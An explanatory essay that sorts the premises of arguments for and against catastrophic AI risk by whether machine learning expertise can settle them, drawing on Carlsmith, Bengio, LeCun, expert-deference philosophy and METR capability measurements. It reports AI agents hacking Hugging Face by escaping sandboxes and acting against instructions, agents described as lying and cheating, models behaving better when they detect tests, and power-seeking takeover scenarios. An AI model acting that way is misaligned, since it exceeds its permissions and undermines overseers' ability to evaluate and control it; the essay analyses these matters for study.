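# Which premises of AI risk arguments depend on machine learning expertise

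## The arguments for and against catastrophic AI risk, premise by premise

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do harm on the scale of a whole civilisation. The worst case is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People worried about this before the technology existed. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned the public to expect intelligent machines to take control (Vold and Harris, 2021, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*).

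No AI catastrophe has happened, so neither side can argue from past cases. Both argue from chains of premises, and judging those premises takes different kinds of knowledge. Some concern machine learning (ML), which means building AI systems by training them on data or feedback instead of writing their behaviour by hand. Others concern what companies will pay for, how well people can defend a power grid, or what would count as losing the future. An ML finding may settle a premise, make it more or less probable, or have no bearing on it.

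Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are among the world's leading ML experts. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. They are friends who have debated catastrophic risk many times without agreeing. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun says he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. A week earlier, Bengio had told the UN Security Council that it faced an unprecedented threat (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

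LeCun and Bengio disagree even about events that both accept took place. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blames the engineering: the agents did what people had asked of them, and the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them, failed. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, traces this and similar incidents to the way companies train their models, and he expects the behaviour to grow more severe with capability unless the training changes. He also told the Security Council that the agents had acted against instructions. Checking the logs can settle that part of the disagreement. The two explanations are otherwise compatible, since flawed sandboxes explain how the agents got out and training may explain why they exploited the flaw. It remains unclear what the incident implies about much stronger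 systems, and whether people will have fixed the problem by the time those systems exist.

Bengio has held both positions. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that he played down colleagues' warnings for years, which he calls motivated reasoning. ChatGPT changed his mind. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. Technical evidence therefore changed his premise about timelines, but by his own account, motivated reasoning had also kept him from accepting the conclusion.

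### How developers train a model, and when it acts as an agent

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, so that its outputs gradually improve. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into stages, two of which matter most for arguments about risk. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and acquires broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers prepare the model for use by training it further on selected examples and applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model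 produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Engineers choose the data, the scoring and the size of the network, but they do not write its behaviour, and they cannot easily work it out from the weights. The scores cover the situations that came up in training, so developers have to test or predict how the network will behave in others.

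A model on its own turns an input into an output. Developers make it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, and to software that lets it work through many steps towards a goal, which the user often states in ordinary language. Researchers say that such systems "seek" or "try" to do things. Bengio stresses that these words are shorthand. Training that rewards certain results produces a system that acts much as it would if it wanted those results, and his argument doesn't require the system to be conscious.

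### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most explicit versions of the case for concern while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether six things will all come true by 2070:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties, described below.
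2. Incentives: companies, governments or others have strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways on the inputs they meet in use than to build ones that do, yet still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects, say more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
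5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The three properties in the first premise are advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to choose and carry out plans that serve its objectives, or does something close enough to this that the description predicts its behaviour. A thermostat does not plan in this sense. A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human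 players of the board game Go, as a planner, but its model covers only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the six estimates to get the probability that all of them are true. His result was about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent a year later. He words the premises more carefully than many summaries do. The second can be false even if the first is true, because many valuable tasks, such as translation, may not need an agent that plans. Carlsmith lists this among several reasons for doubt. The third compares two difficulties and leaves open that someone could build a safe system. In the sixth, he is concerned with disempowerment that systems beyond human control impose on people, and he does not assume that humans should always keep power.

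The third and fourth premises rest on two more general theses. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review the objections to both in *Artificial Intelligence*. One objection to both theses is that the goals that matter are the ones future systems will actually have, and those will not be a random draw from all possible goals. The argument for catastrophic risk also needs a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that the leading defences do not establish it.

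Bengio's *FAQ* has a shorter chain of four statements. (A) Within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. (B) Someone will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic goal. (C) Someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, that is, in pursuit of aims its makers did not intend. (D) Existing defences will protect humanity anyway. He approximates the risk as

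P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. With invented probabilities of 50 percent each for A, B and C and 90 percent for D, the risk is 3.75 percent. If D rises to 99 percent, the risk falls to a tenth of that. Two people could therefore agree on every statement about building and instructing AI and still give risk estimates that differ tenfold, because one of them trusts the world's defences more. Bengio says the exercise takes expertise in several areas, "not just in AI".

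Some versions of the argument add an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Vold and Harris present this as the traditional route to a system with a decisive advantage over humans, though they note that later authors describe others. Carlsmith puts little weight on it. Bales and colleagues treat it as a separate argument that makes the power-seeking argument more worrying. The power-seeking argument does not depend on it, since AI could also gain power through the number of its copies or because people hand it over. Rejecting the intelligence explosion therefore removes one route to disempowerment, and perhaps much of the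 urgency, but does not answer Carlsmith's argument.

The arguments also differ in how strong their conclusions are. The one that Vold and Harris reconstruct concludes that it is *possible* to build AI that threatens humanity's existence, which a sceptic can accept while still thinking the danger remote. Carlsmith's premises are predictions about what will happen, which makes them harder to defend but much more relevant to any decision.

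### The sceptical arguments

Sceptics of catastrophic AI risk set out their premises less often than those who argue that the risk is real. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that most sceptical arguments appear in interviews and opinion pieces, and reconstructs three of them in numbered steps.

LeCun's main technical argument is that current methods will stall. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports on LeCun's remarks in Seoul in October. LeCun said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated. He said it does not understand the physical world well enough, and that doing so would take a new kind of system. He expects gradual progress across many fields, so no all-powerful AI will suddenly appear. This argument bears on Carlsmith's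 first premise and on the intelligence explosion. It suggests that the first premise will come true later more than it suggests that the premise is false, because LeCun wants researchers to build that new kind of system. His exception for mathematics and software is also a large one, because they make up so much of AI research. Bengio replies in the *FAQ* that his concern never assumed that scaling up present methods would be enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that progress up to 2030 could plateau, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

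Other critics accept the progress but expect its effects to come slowly. The best known are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the computer. They argue that a capability's diffusion, the spread of its use across an economy, is slower than its invention, because organisations have to change their habits and meet safety rules before they entrust anything important to it. If so, people will have time to notice failures and correct them. Against this view, Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. But a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not handed it control of anything, so figures for use are weak evidence about the step that worries Carlsmith.

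Others argue that people will intervene in time. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument, a dangerous superintelligence could arise only after humanity had passed several checkpoints, at each of which people could stop: building the system, giving up control of the resources it runs on, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons, and failing to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues answer that the later checkpoints offer little protection, since a superintelligence would by definition be far better than humans at planning and persuasion. That answer applies only to systems that fit the definition. The checkpoints still offer protection against weaker systems, but it is an open question whether people will use them. People did not prevent the recent incidents, though LeCun may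 well be right that they were "totally preventable".

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complains that the whole worry is unfalsifiable. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts his argument into premises of several types. He defines claims without testable hypotheses as speculation, not science. He also makes the evaluative claim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. And he asserts as fact that the doomsday story contradicts itself, because it imagines machines able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule derails them. This last premise fails if the orthogonality thesis is true, since skill at reaching goals would then guarantee nothing about the goals. The complaint about testability is partly right. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that many of his readers would live to see his claims confirmed or falsified, and people can test his early premises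 well before then, but no one can run a trial of the fifth. Vold and Harris concede that estimates of such unprecedented events are subjective.

Finally, the argument from distraction has two premises, according to Swoboda and colleagues. The first is that talk of existential risk encourages investment, lets technology executives dominate policy and makes companies and politicians focus on the future. The second is that, if it has these effects, it draws attention away from the harms AI does now. They find little evidence for most of this. California's governor, for instance, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Even if the argument were sound, it would not count against any of Carlsmith's six premises, because it concerns the effects of talking about a danger rather than the danger itself.

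In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) makes a complaint of this kind and also attacks the fifth premise directly. He argues that a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He also writes that he has never seen its proponents explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would go from wanting to kill everyone to doing it, and that he sees little reason to think AI company staff have broad knowledge of the world outside their technical field. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, and his doubts are about war and human resilience.

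### A first guess at who knows what

On its face, each premise seems to belong to some field or other. The assignments here are a first guess, from the wording alone.

| Premise | Which side uses it | Knowledge it seems to need |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: capable, planning, strategically aware AI becomes feasible | Concerned | ML |
| Incentives: strong reasons to build and deploy it | Concerned | Economics, politics |
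| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build | Concerned | ML |
| High-impact failures: deployed systems seek power, with huge damage | Concerned | ML, security |
| Disempowerment: humanity permanently loses power | Concerned | Security, military and political history |
| Catastrophe: that loss is existential | Concerned | Ethics, value judgment |
| Instrumental convergence and orthogonality | Concerned | Philosophy, decision theory |
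| Intelligence explosion | Concerned, in some versions | ML, economics of research |
| Current methods will stall | Sceptical | ML |
| AI spreads slowly, like other technologies | Sceptical | Economics, history of technology |
| People will intervene in time | Sceptical | Politics, security |
| The worry is unfalsifiable | Sceptical | Philosophy of science |
| The worry is a distraction | Sceptical | Political science, value judgment |

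Several of these premises combine ML questions with questions from other fields. In the first, whether a system will outperform the best human strategists is partly a question for ML, but whether that skill "grants significant power" depends on how today's world works, and whether the system is "affordable" depends partly on the price of chips and electricity. The third premise seems to depend most on ML, but it includes a clause about systems being attractive enough to deploy, and what attracts buyers and managers is outside ML. It helps to split such premises into narrower claims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument in shorter claims, one of which is that some AI systems will be aware that they are AI systems and of whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test a model for this awareness without first judging how much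 power it could gain.

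## When an expert's word should settle a question

A reader who knows which field a premise belongs to knows whom to ask, but still has to decide whether to believe the answer. Deferring to an expert means accepting a claim because the expert makes it, without checking the reasons. People routinely defer to doctors, mechanics and weather forecasters, and could hardly manage otherwise. Deference gets difficult when experts contradict each other or when a question lies partly outside their field, and arguments about catastrophic AI risk have both problems.

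In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) counts people as experts in a field if they have many true beliefs about it and can use them to answer new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert needs only a thorough knowledge of the evidence and of leading researchers' views on it. Bengio and LeCun are both experts on ML in the strong sense. But they disagree so sharply about catastrophic risk that at least one of them must be largely wrong, so at most one can be an expert on that question in the strong sense.

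### Choosing between two experts

Goldman asks how a layperson could reasonably trust one expert over another without first learning the field. He lists five sources of evidence:

- The experts' arguments. A layperson usually cannot check the premises, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing.
- Agreement from other experts.
- Appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials.
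- Interests and biases. Goldman cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies that nonprofit organisations sponsored, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those that drug companies sponsored.
- Track record. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but on the day anyone can look up and see whether the astronomer was right. Goldman thinks this may be the best evidence a layperson has.

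Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, which Goldman shows with a little probability theory. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H, and then expert Y turns out to believe it too. How far this should move a layperson towards H depends on the product of two ratios:

When two experts, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H, the strength of their beliefs as evidence for H is [P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]. The first factor is how many times more likely X is to believe H if it is true than if it is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X believes H. If Y would believe H whenever X does, the second factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

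Suppose, to use invented numbers, that X has an 80 percent chance of believing H if it is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. X's belief is then four times as likely if H is true, which should take a layperson from even odds to 80 percent confidence. If Y is equally reliable and judges independently, Y's agreement should raise that confidence to about 94 percent. But if Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement adds nothing, and neither would the agreement of a thousand more people like Y. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that this proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, though he accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea. A long list of signatures on an open letter about AI risk, whether alarmed or dismissive, may be much weaker evidence than its length suggests.

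Another philosopher, Neil Levy, objects in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that laypeople cannot apply these criteria in any depth without the expertise they lack. Smooth rebuttals may only show that someone debates well. Scientists depend on each other's work, mostly in healthy ways, so it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell healthy dependence from groupthink. Both sides of a long dispute usually have people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of following the money. If a track record were plain enough for anyone to read, the dispute would probably have ended already. Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have, for example from a university they respect to a professor who works there. That goes well only if they already trusted the right institutions.

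The AI dispute fits Levy's description closely. Credentials do not separate Bengio from LeCun. AI companies are accused of having reasons both to play down the danger and to exaggerate it. Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that people whose careers depend on unobstructed AI development cannot judge its dangers impartially, while Marcus argues that AI companies have grown rich on talk of doom. No one has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. Experts also sometimes withhold their arguments. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, complains that some AI researchers put a number on the chance of catastrophe without showing how they reached it, which leaves outsiders unable to tell an expert's estimate from a guess. Carlsmith's six separate estimates are better in this respect because readers can see which one an ML researcher is well placed to correct.

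Levy's objection is strong when a layperson hopes to pick the more reliable expert on AI risk as a whole. It is weaker on narrower questions, some of which anyone can check. Levy himself says he can see whether ChatGPT is working or has broken down without understanding how it functions.

### Experts outside their own field

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then told the public that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested such doses and did not find the effects he promised. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Nathan Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling as his first example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks competence. For Ballantyne, being competent in a field means having enough of its evidence and enough skill to interpret that evidence, and a trespasser may lack either or both. He criticises experts for holding confident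 opinions on questions outside their competence, but not for investigating those questions.

Most trespassing is harder to spot than Pauling's, because many questions belong to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all have evidence about what killed the dinosaurs. Several of Carlsmith's premises are also hybridized. An ML researcher who is sure that people would stop a hostile AI in time is trespassing on security and politics. Philosophers trespass on ML if they are sure that present training methods will lead to superhuman systems.

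Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has no relevant evidence, which is fair against astrology but rarely against a real discipline. Another is that the trespasser's own evidence already settles the matter, but then it is hard to explain why informed people still disagree. The most common defence is that the trespasser's skills carry over, and sometimes they do. In one study, historians who did not specialise in America interpreted conflicting documents about a battle of the American Revolution better than high school students did, though less well than specialists. But psychologists have found that skills transfer poorly between dissimilar tasks, and even a trespasser with the right skills may not know the other field's evidence. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often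 than most philosophers allow. In their view, trespassers almost always lack a sense of whom to take seriously and when to be cautious about disagreeing, which comes from long experience in a field.

Two remedies in Ballantyne's paper suit arguments about AI well. Experts can make conditional claims. For example, an ML researcher might say that *if* power grids are as weakly defended as some security specialists believe, a system with certain abilities could shut them down. Experts can also check their answer with a colleague from the other field before relying on it. Carlsmith's argument and Bengio's formula are both suited to this because different people can supply different probabilities.

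An outsider can take part in such an exchange without becoming a researcher. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in their book *Rethinking Expertise*, distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to speak its language fluently without being able to do the work. Collins spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine other physicists in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not tell, and two chose Collins.

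Someone who cannot train a neural network may still be able to follow and criticise arguments about neural networks. But Collins needed years of conversation with specialists to reach that level of understanding, and reading a few popular articles about AI is not enough. ML researchers who want to judge military or economic premises likewise need years of conversation with specialists in those fields.

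### Which of an ML researcher's judgments experience makes reliable

Even inside their own field, experts are better at some tasks than others. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, reports that intuition becomes skilled only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and people get enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Kahneman and Klein largely agreed on this question even though they came from rival schools. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters, nurses and others whose quick judgments were impressively good.

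Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could recognise infants with a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Forecasters of distant political events do not meet them. In a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated specialists forecast such events no better than untrained newspaper readers. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions are met, since people feel sure of unskilled intuitions too. Kahneman and Klein also think that most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their job, and that neither they nor observers can easily tell which parts those are.

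An ML researcher's judgments vary in the same way. The table grades some of them by what each task involves, but the grades are rough and nobody has measured them.

| Judgment | Is the environment regular? | Is feedback prompt and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Why a training run is failing | Mostly | Yes, within hours or days |
| How much a somewhat larger model will reduce prediction errors | Largely | Yes, once training ends |
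| Which research idea will pay off | Partly | Slow and noisy |
| How a model will behave with millions of users | Partly, as users and uses keep changing | Mixed, since some failures go unnoticed |
| What AI will be able to do in ten years | Doubtful | After ten years |
| Whether humanity would keep control of superhuman AI | Unknown, with no past cases | None before the event |

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and confirmed his hunches. Safety testing could mislead researchers in a similar way. If a model can tell a test from real use and behaves better in the test, repeated good results will make researchers more confident but no more accurate.

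These conditions apply to intuition. An expert who can derive an answer from well-tested theory does not need to have seen the case before. Astronomers can predict the eclipse of 2130 this way. ML has some regularities that allow such predictions, but no theory from which anyone can calculate what goals a new training method will produce. Researchers have to rely on experiments and intuition to answer that question, and their intuition comes mostly from weaker systems.

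### The agreement test

One way to find the technical part of a premise is to ask whether people would still dispute it if all ML researchers agreed on the technical facts. These facts include how developers build and train the systems, what the systems do under given conditions, and what mechanism makes them do it. They don't include researchers' opinions about society or their overall estimates of the risk. If the dispute would end, an ML finding can settle the premise. If it would shrink or shift, ML can inform the premise, and if it would continue unchanged, ML has no bearing on it.

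An easy case is the claim that some AI systems can tell whether they are in training or in use. If every ML researcher agreed, after testing a model and examining its internal workings, that it could do this, the dispute about that model would be over. The argument for risk depends only on that ability, though a philosopher might still ask whether the model is aware of anything in the sense that people are.

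Machine learning expertise can settle only part of Carlsmith's fourth premise, which is about power-seeking that does more than a trillion dollars of damage. Suppose every ML researcher agreed that a certain model tries to gain unauthorized access in one out of every ten million tasks, and agreed on why. If people gave it a billion tasks a day, it would make a hundred attempts a day. Whether these would cause a trillion dollars of damage depends on which systems the model can reach, how quickly security staff notice, and whether banks and hospitals can undo the harm. Two informed people could agree about the model while one expects regular minor incidents and the other expects a disaster within the year.

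ML researchers could refute the same premise on their own, although they could not establish it alone. If they agreed that no deployed system would ever seek power in unintended ways, the premise would be false, whatever experts on banks or hospitals said. Carlsmith's argument needs all six premises, so one decisive technical refutation would defeat it. A sceptic can reasonably look for a single such finding, while a defender of the argument needs support from several fields.

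Levy would probably object to this test as well. He argues that even judging whether an expert has trespassed takes expertise, because one has to know where fields end and which skills carry over. That is a fair objection to applying the test to hard cases without consulting experts. To judge how much of the fourth premise is technical, for example, it helps to ask both an ML researcher and someone who works in bank security. But a layperson can see that no experiment on a neural network will show whether a world run by benevolent machines would count as a catastrophe. Applying the test is also easier than deciding who is right about AI risk, since Bengio and LeCun could agree on which of their disagreements an experiment would resolve.

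### Two cases from nuclear physics

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller, who was among them, raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough heat to fuse more until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report dated 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy released by fusion with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation, since the reaction dies out if the losses are larger at every temperature. They found that they were, although the margin fell to a factor of about 1.6 at extremely high temperatures, and they recommended further work.

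Physicists were the right people to answer Teller's question. An economist or a philosopher would have had nothing useful to say about nitrogen, and once the physicists agreed on the energy balance, there was little left to dispute about ignition. They could still have made a mistake in the calculation, as the designers of a later American hydrogen bomb did. It exploded in 1954 with about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing.

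Deciding how large a chance of error is acceptable is different from estimating that chance. In an interview that Pearl Buck published in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, recalled that he would not have gone ahead if the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been higher than about three in a million. Bethe later insisted that ignition had been impossible and that there had never been any such probability. With some 2.3 billion people alive at the time, three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations. Physicists could estimate how reliable their calculation was, but they could not use physics to determine whether the bomb was worth that risk, or whether they were entitled to accept it on behalf of people who did not know about it.

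Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus, and no one alive had more authority on it, but he was wrong about the future of his own subject. In September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper. By his own account it irritated him, and soon afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases particles that split others. Nuclear fission, which makes such a reaction possible in practice, was discovered in 1938, and a reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction in December 1942.

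Rutherford was right that in the experiments he knew, almost all the particles physicists fired at nuclei missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. He was wrong to infer that nobody would find a better process. In 1933 physicists could have agreed on every measurement and still disagreed about the future of atomic power, because that future depended on a discovery no one had made. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, he had no way to acquire skill at such predictions, and his mastery of the nucleus probably made this one sound more reliable than it was.

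Rutherford was still better placed to judge than an outsider, since the man who saw the way round the problem was also a physicist and needed to know the physics to see it. We also can't infer how often experts are wrong from one famous error, because people rarely retell the stories of experts who correctly called something impossible. The case does support giving more deference to an expert's report of what experiments have found than to the same expert's forecast of what no one will ever find. AI researchers' own forecasts have a mixed record.

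### How far technical authority reaches

The best argument for giving ML researchers wide authority is that nearly every premise depends on a correct picture of the systems. Someone who thinks engineers write an AI's goals line by line will misjudge how hard those goals are to control. A military historian who asks whether armies could resist an AI has to know what kind of AI it is, because one that plans well but fails whenever a situation changes slightly is a very different opponent from one that plans well and can adapt. Mistakes about the technology therefore lead to mistakes about premises that look non-technical. If this argument is right, ML researchers should have a say on all of these premises, and outsiders' fears may come mostly from misunderstanding.

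*What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* (Katja Grace, 2017) reports answers from a survey by Grace's research group, AI Impacts. Of the 118 ML researchers who answered the question, most thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely from misunderstandings of AI research, though some of them could think this and still be concerned themselves. In written answers, 74 described the misunderstandings. Grace summarises the most common view as being that AI looked good in a few impressive examples, but these were a large share of all it could do, and it often failed at slight variations on them. On this view, no one knew how to make a general AI, so human-level AI was extremely far away.

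Grace deferred to the researchers' criticisms about the state of the art, writing that it would be "truly shocking" if she were right about it and they were wrong, and she tentatively moved her own estimate for general AI later. She did not defer on unemployment or on AI ruling over people, because those were social consequences and the relevant social scientists did not seem to consider them resolved. She also suspected that some researchers had misunderstood the disagreement. If they believed that nobody should worry about a danger decades before it arrives, they would assume that worried people expected it soon.

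Grace reasonably deferred to the survey's respondents on the state of the art, but doing so misled her about timing. Three months before her post, researchers at Google had published the transformer, the network design behind the language models that followed. A single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems, and the survey's description of AI that fails at slight variations is out of date. The respondents knew the systems of their day very well, but like Rutherford, they inferred from the methods they knew that the goal was very far off. Grace accepted that inference along with their description of current systems.

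Yampolskiy denies that AI researchers are the right experts on the danger of AI. He writes that an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put emergency exits, although both subjects belong to construction. Similarly, he says, a computer vision specialist may never have studied how AI systems fail or how people attack them, and many ML researchers do not know the basic concepts of safety research. He also rejects the complaint that leading safety researchers do not write code, arguing that people can understand the danger of biological weapons without working in a laboratory.

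Studying AI's risks is different from building AI, so building it is not enough to make someone an authority on catastrophe. But people who study the risks still need help from those who understand the systems, just as a fire engineer deciding where to place exits has to ask someone who understands the material how long the walls will stand. Fire engineers have also learned from many fires, whereas people who study AI catastrophes have none to learn from. Safety researchers get prompt feedback when they test existing models, so their word should carry weight on how those models behave. But they have had no more practice than anyone else at judging whether humanity would lose control of a superhuman system. Many of them also chose the field because they already found the danger plausible, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who started out undecided.

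## How capable AI will become, and when

Carlsmith's first premise says that AI will reach a certain level of capability by a certain date, and people may reject it for different reasons. Some think today's systems are worse than their reputation. Others accept the test results but expect present methods to stop improving, or expect machines to match people eventually, though not for fifty years. ML researchers can establish what current systems do on a given set of tasks. They can also inform the dispute about whether progress will stall, since they know a good deal about why methods fail, but they cannot test a method that nobody has invented. The date also depends on how many chips companies can buy, how much electricity they can get and how long investors keep funding them, so predicting it requires economists, engineers and forecasters as well as ML researchers.

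### What current systems can do

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and grades tasks by how long they take a person. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which come from software engineering, ML and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

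P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, t / h is 1 and the success rate is one half. The 80 percent horizon, the task length at which the same curve crosses 80 percent, is shorter.

An agent with a two-hour horizon has, on average, an even chance of success on tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's professionals also start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for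 a new hire than for someone familiar with it.

When METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, it found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR warned at the same time that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

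The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitted model lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent.

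METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark. Agents do worse at work without those features. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing a new evaluation of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, but rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

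OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents that work on the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such figures with the horizons implied by the same models' benchmark scores. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark horizon is 33 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. Part of this gap probably comes from the tasks rather than the agents. OpenAI's researchers know their projects, so a job that takes them 20 minutes might take METR's contractors hours. Some of the tasks may also be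 impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If one in seven were, an agent would have to complete 93 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall.

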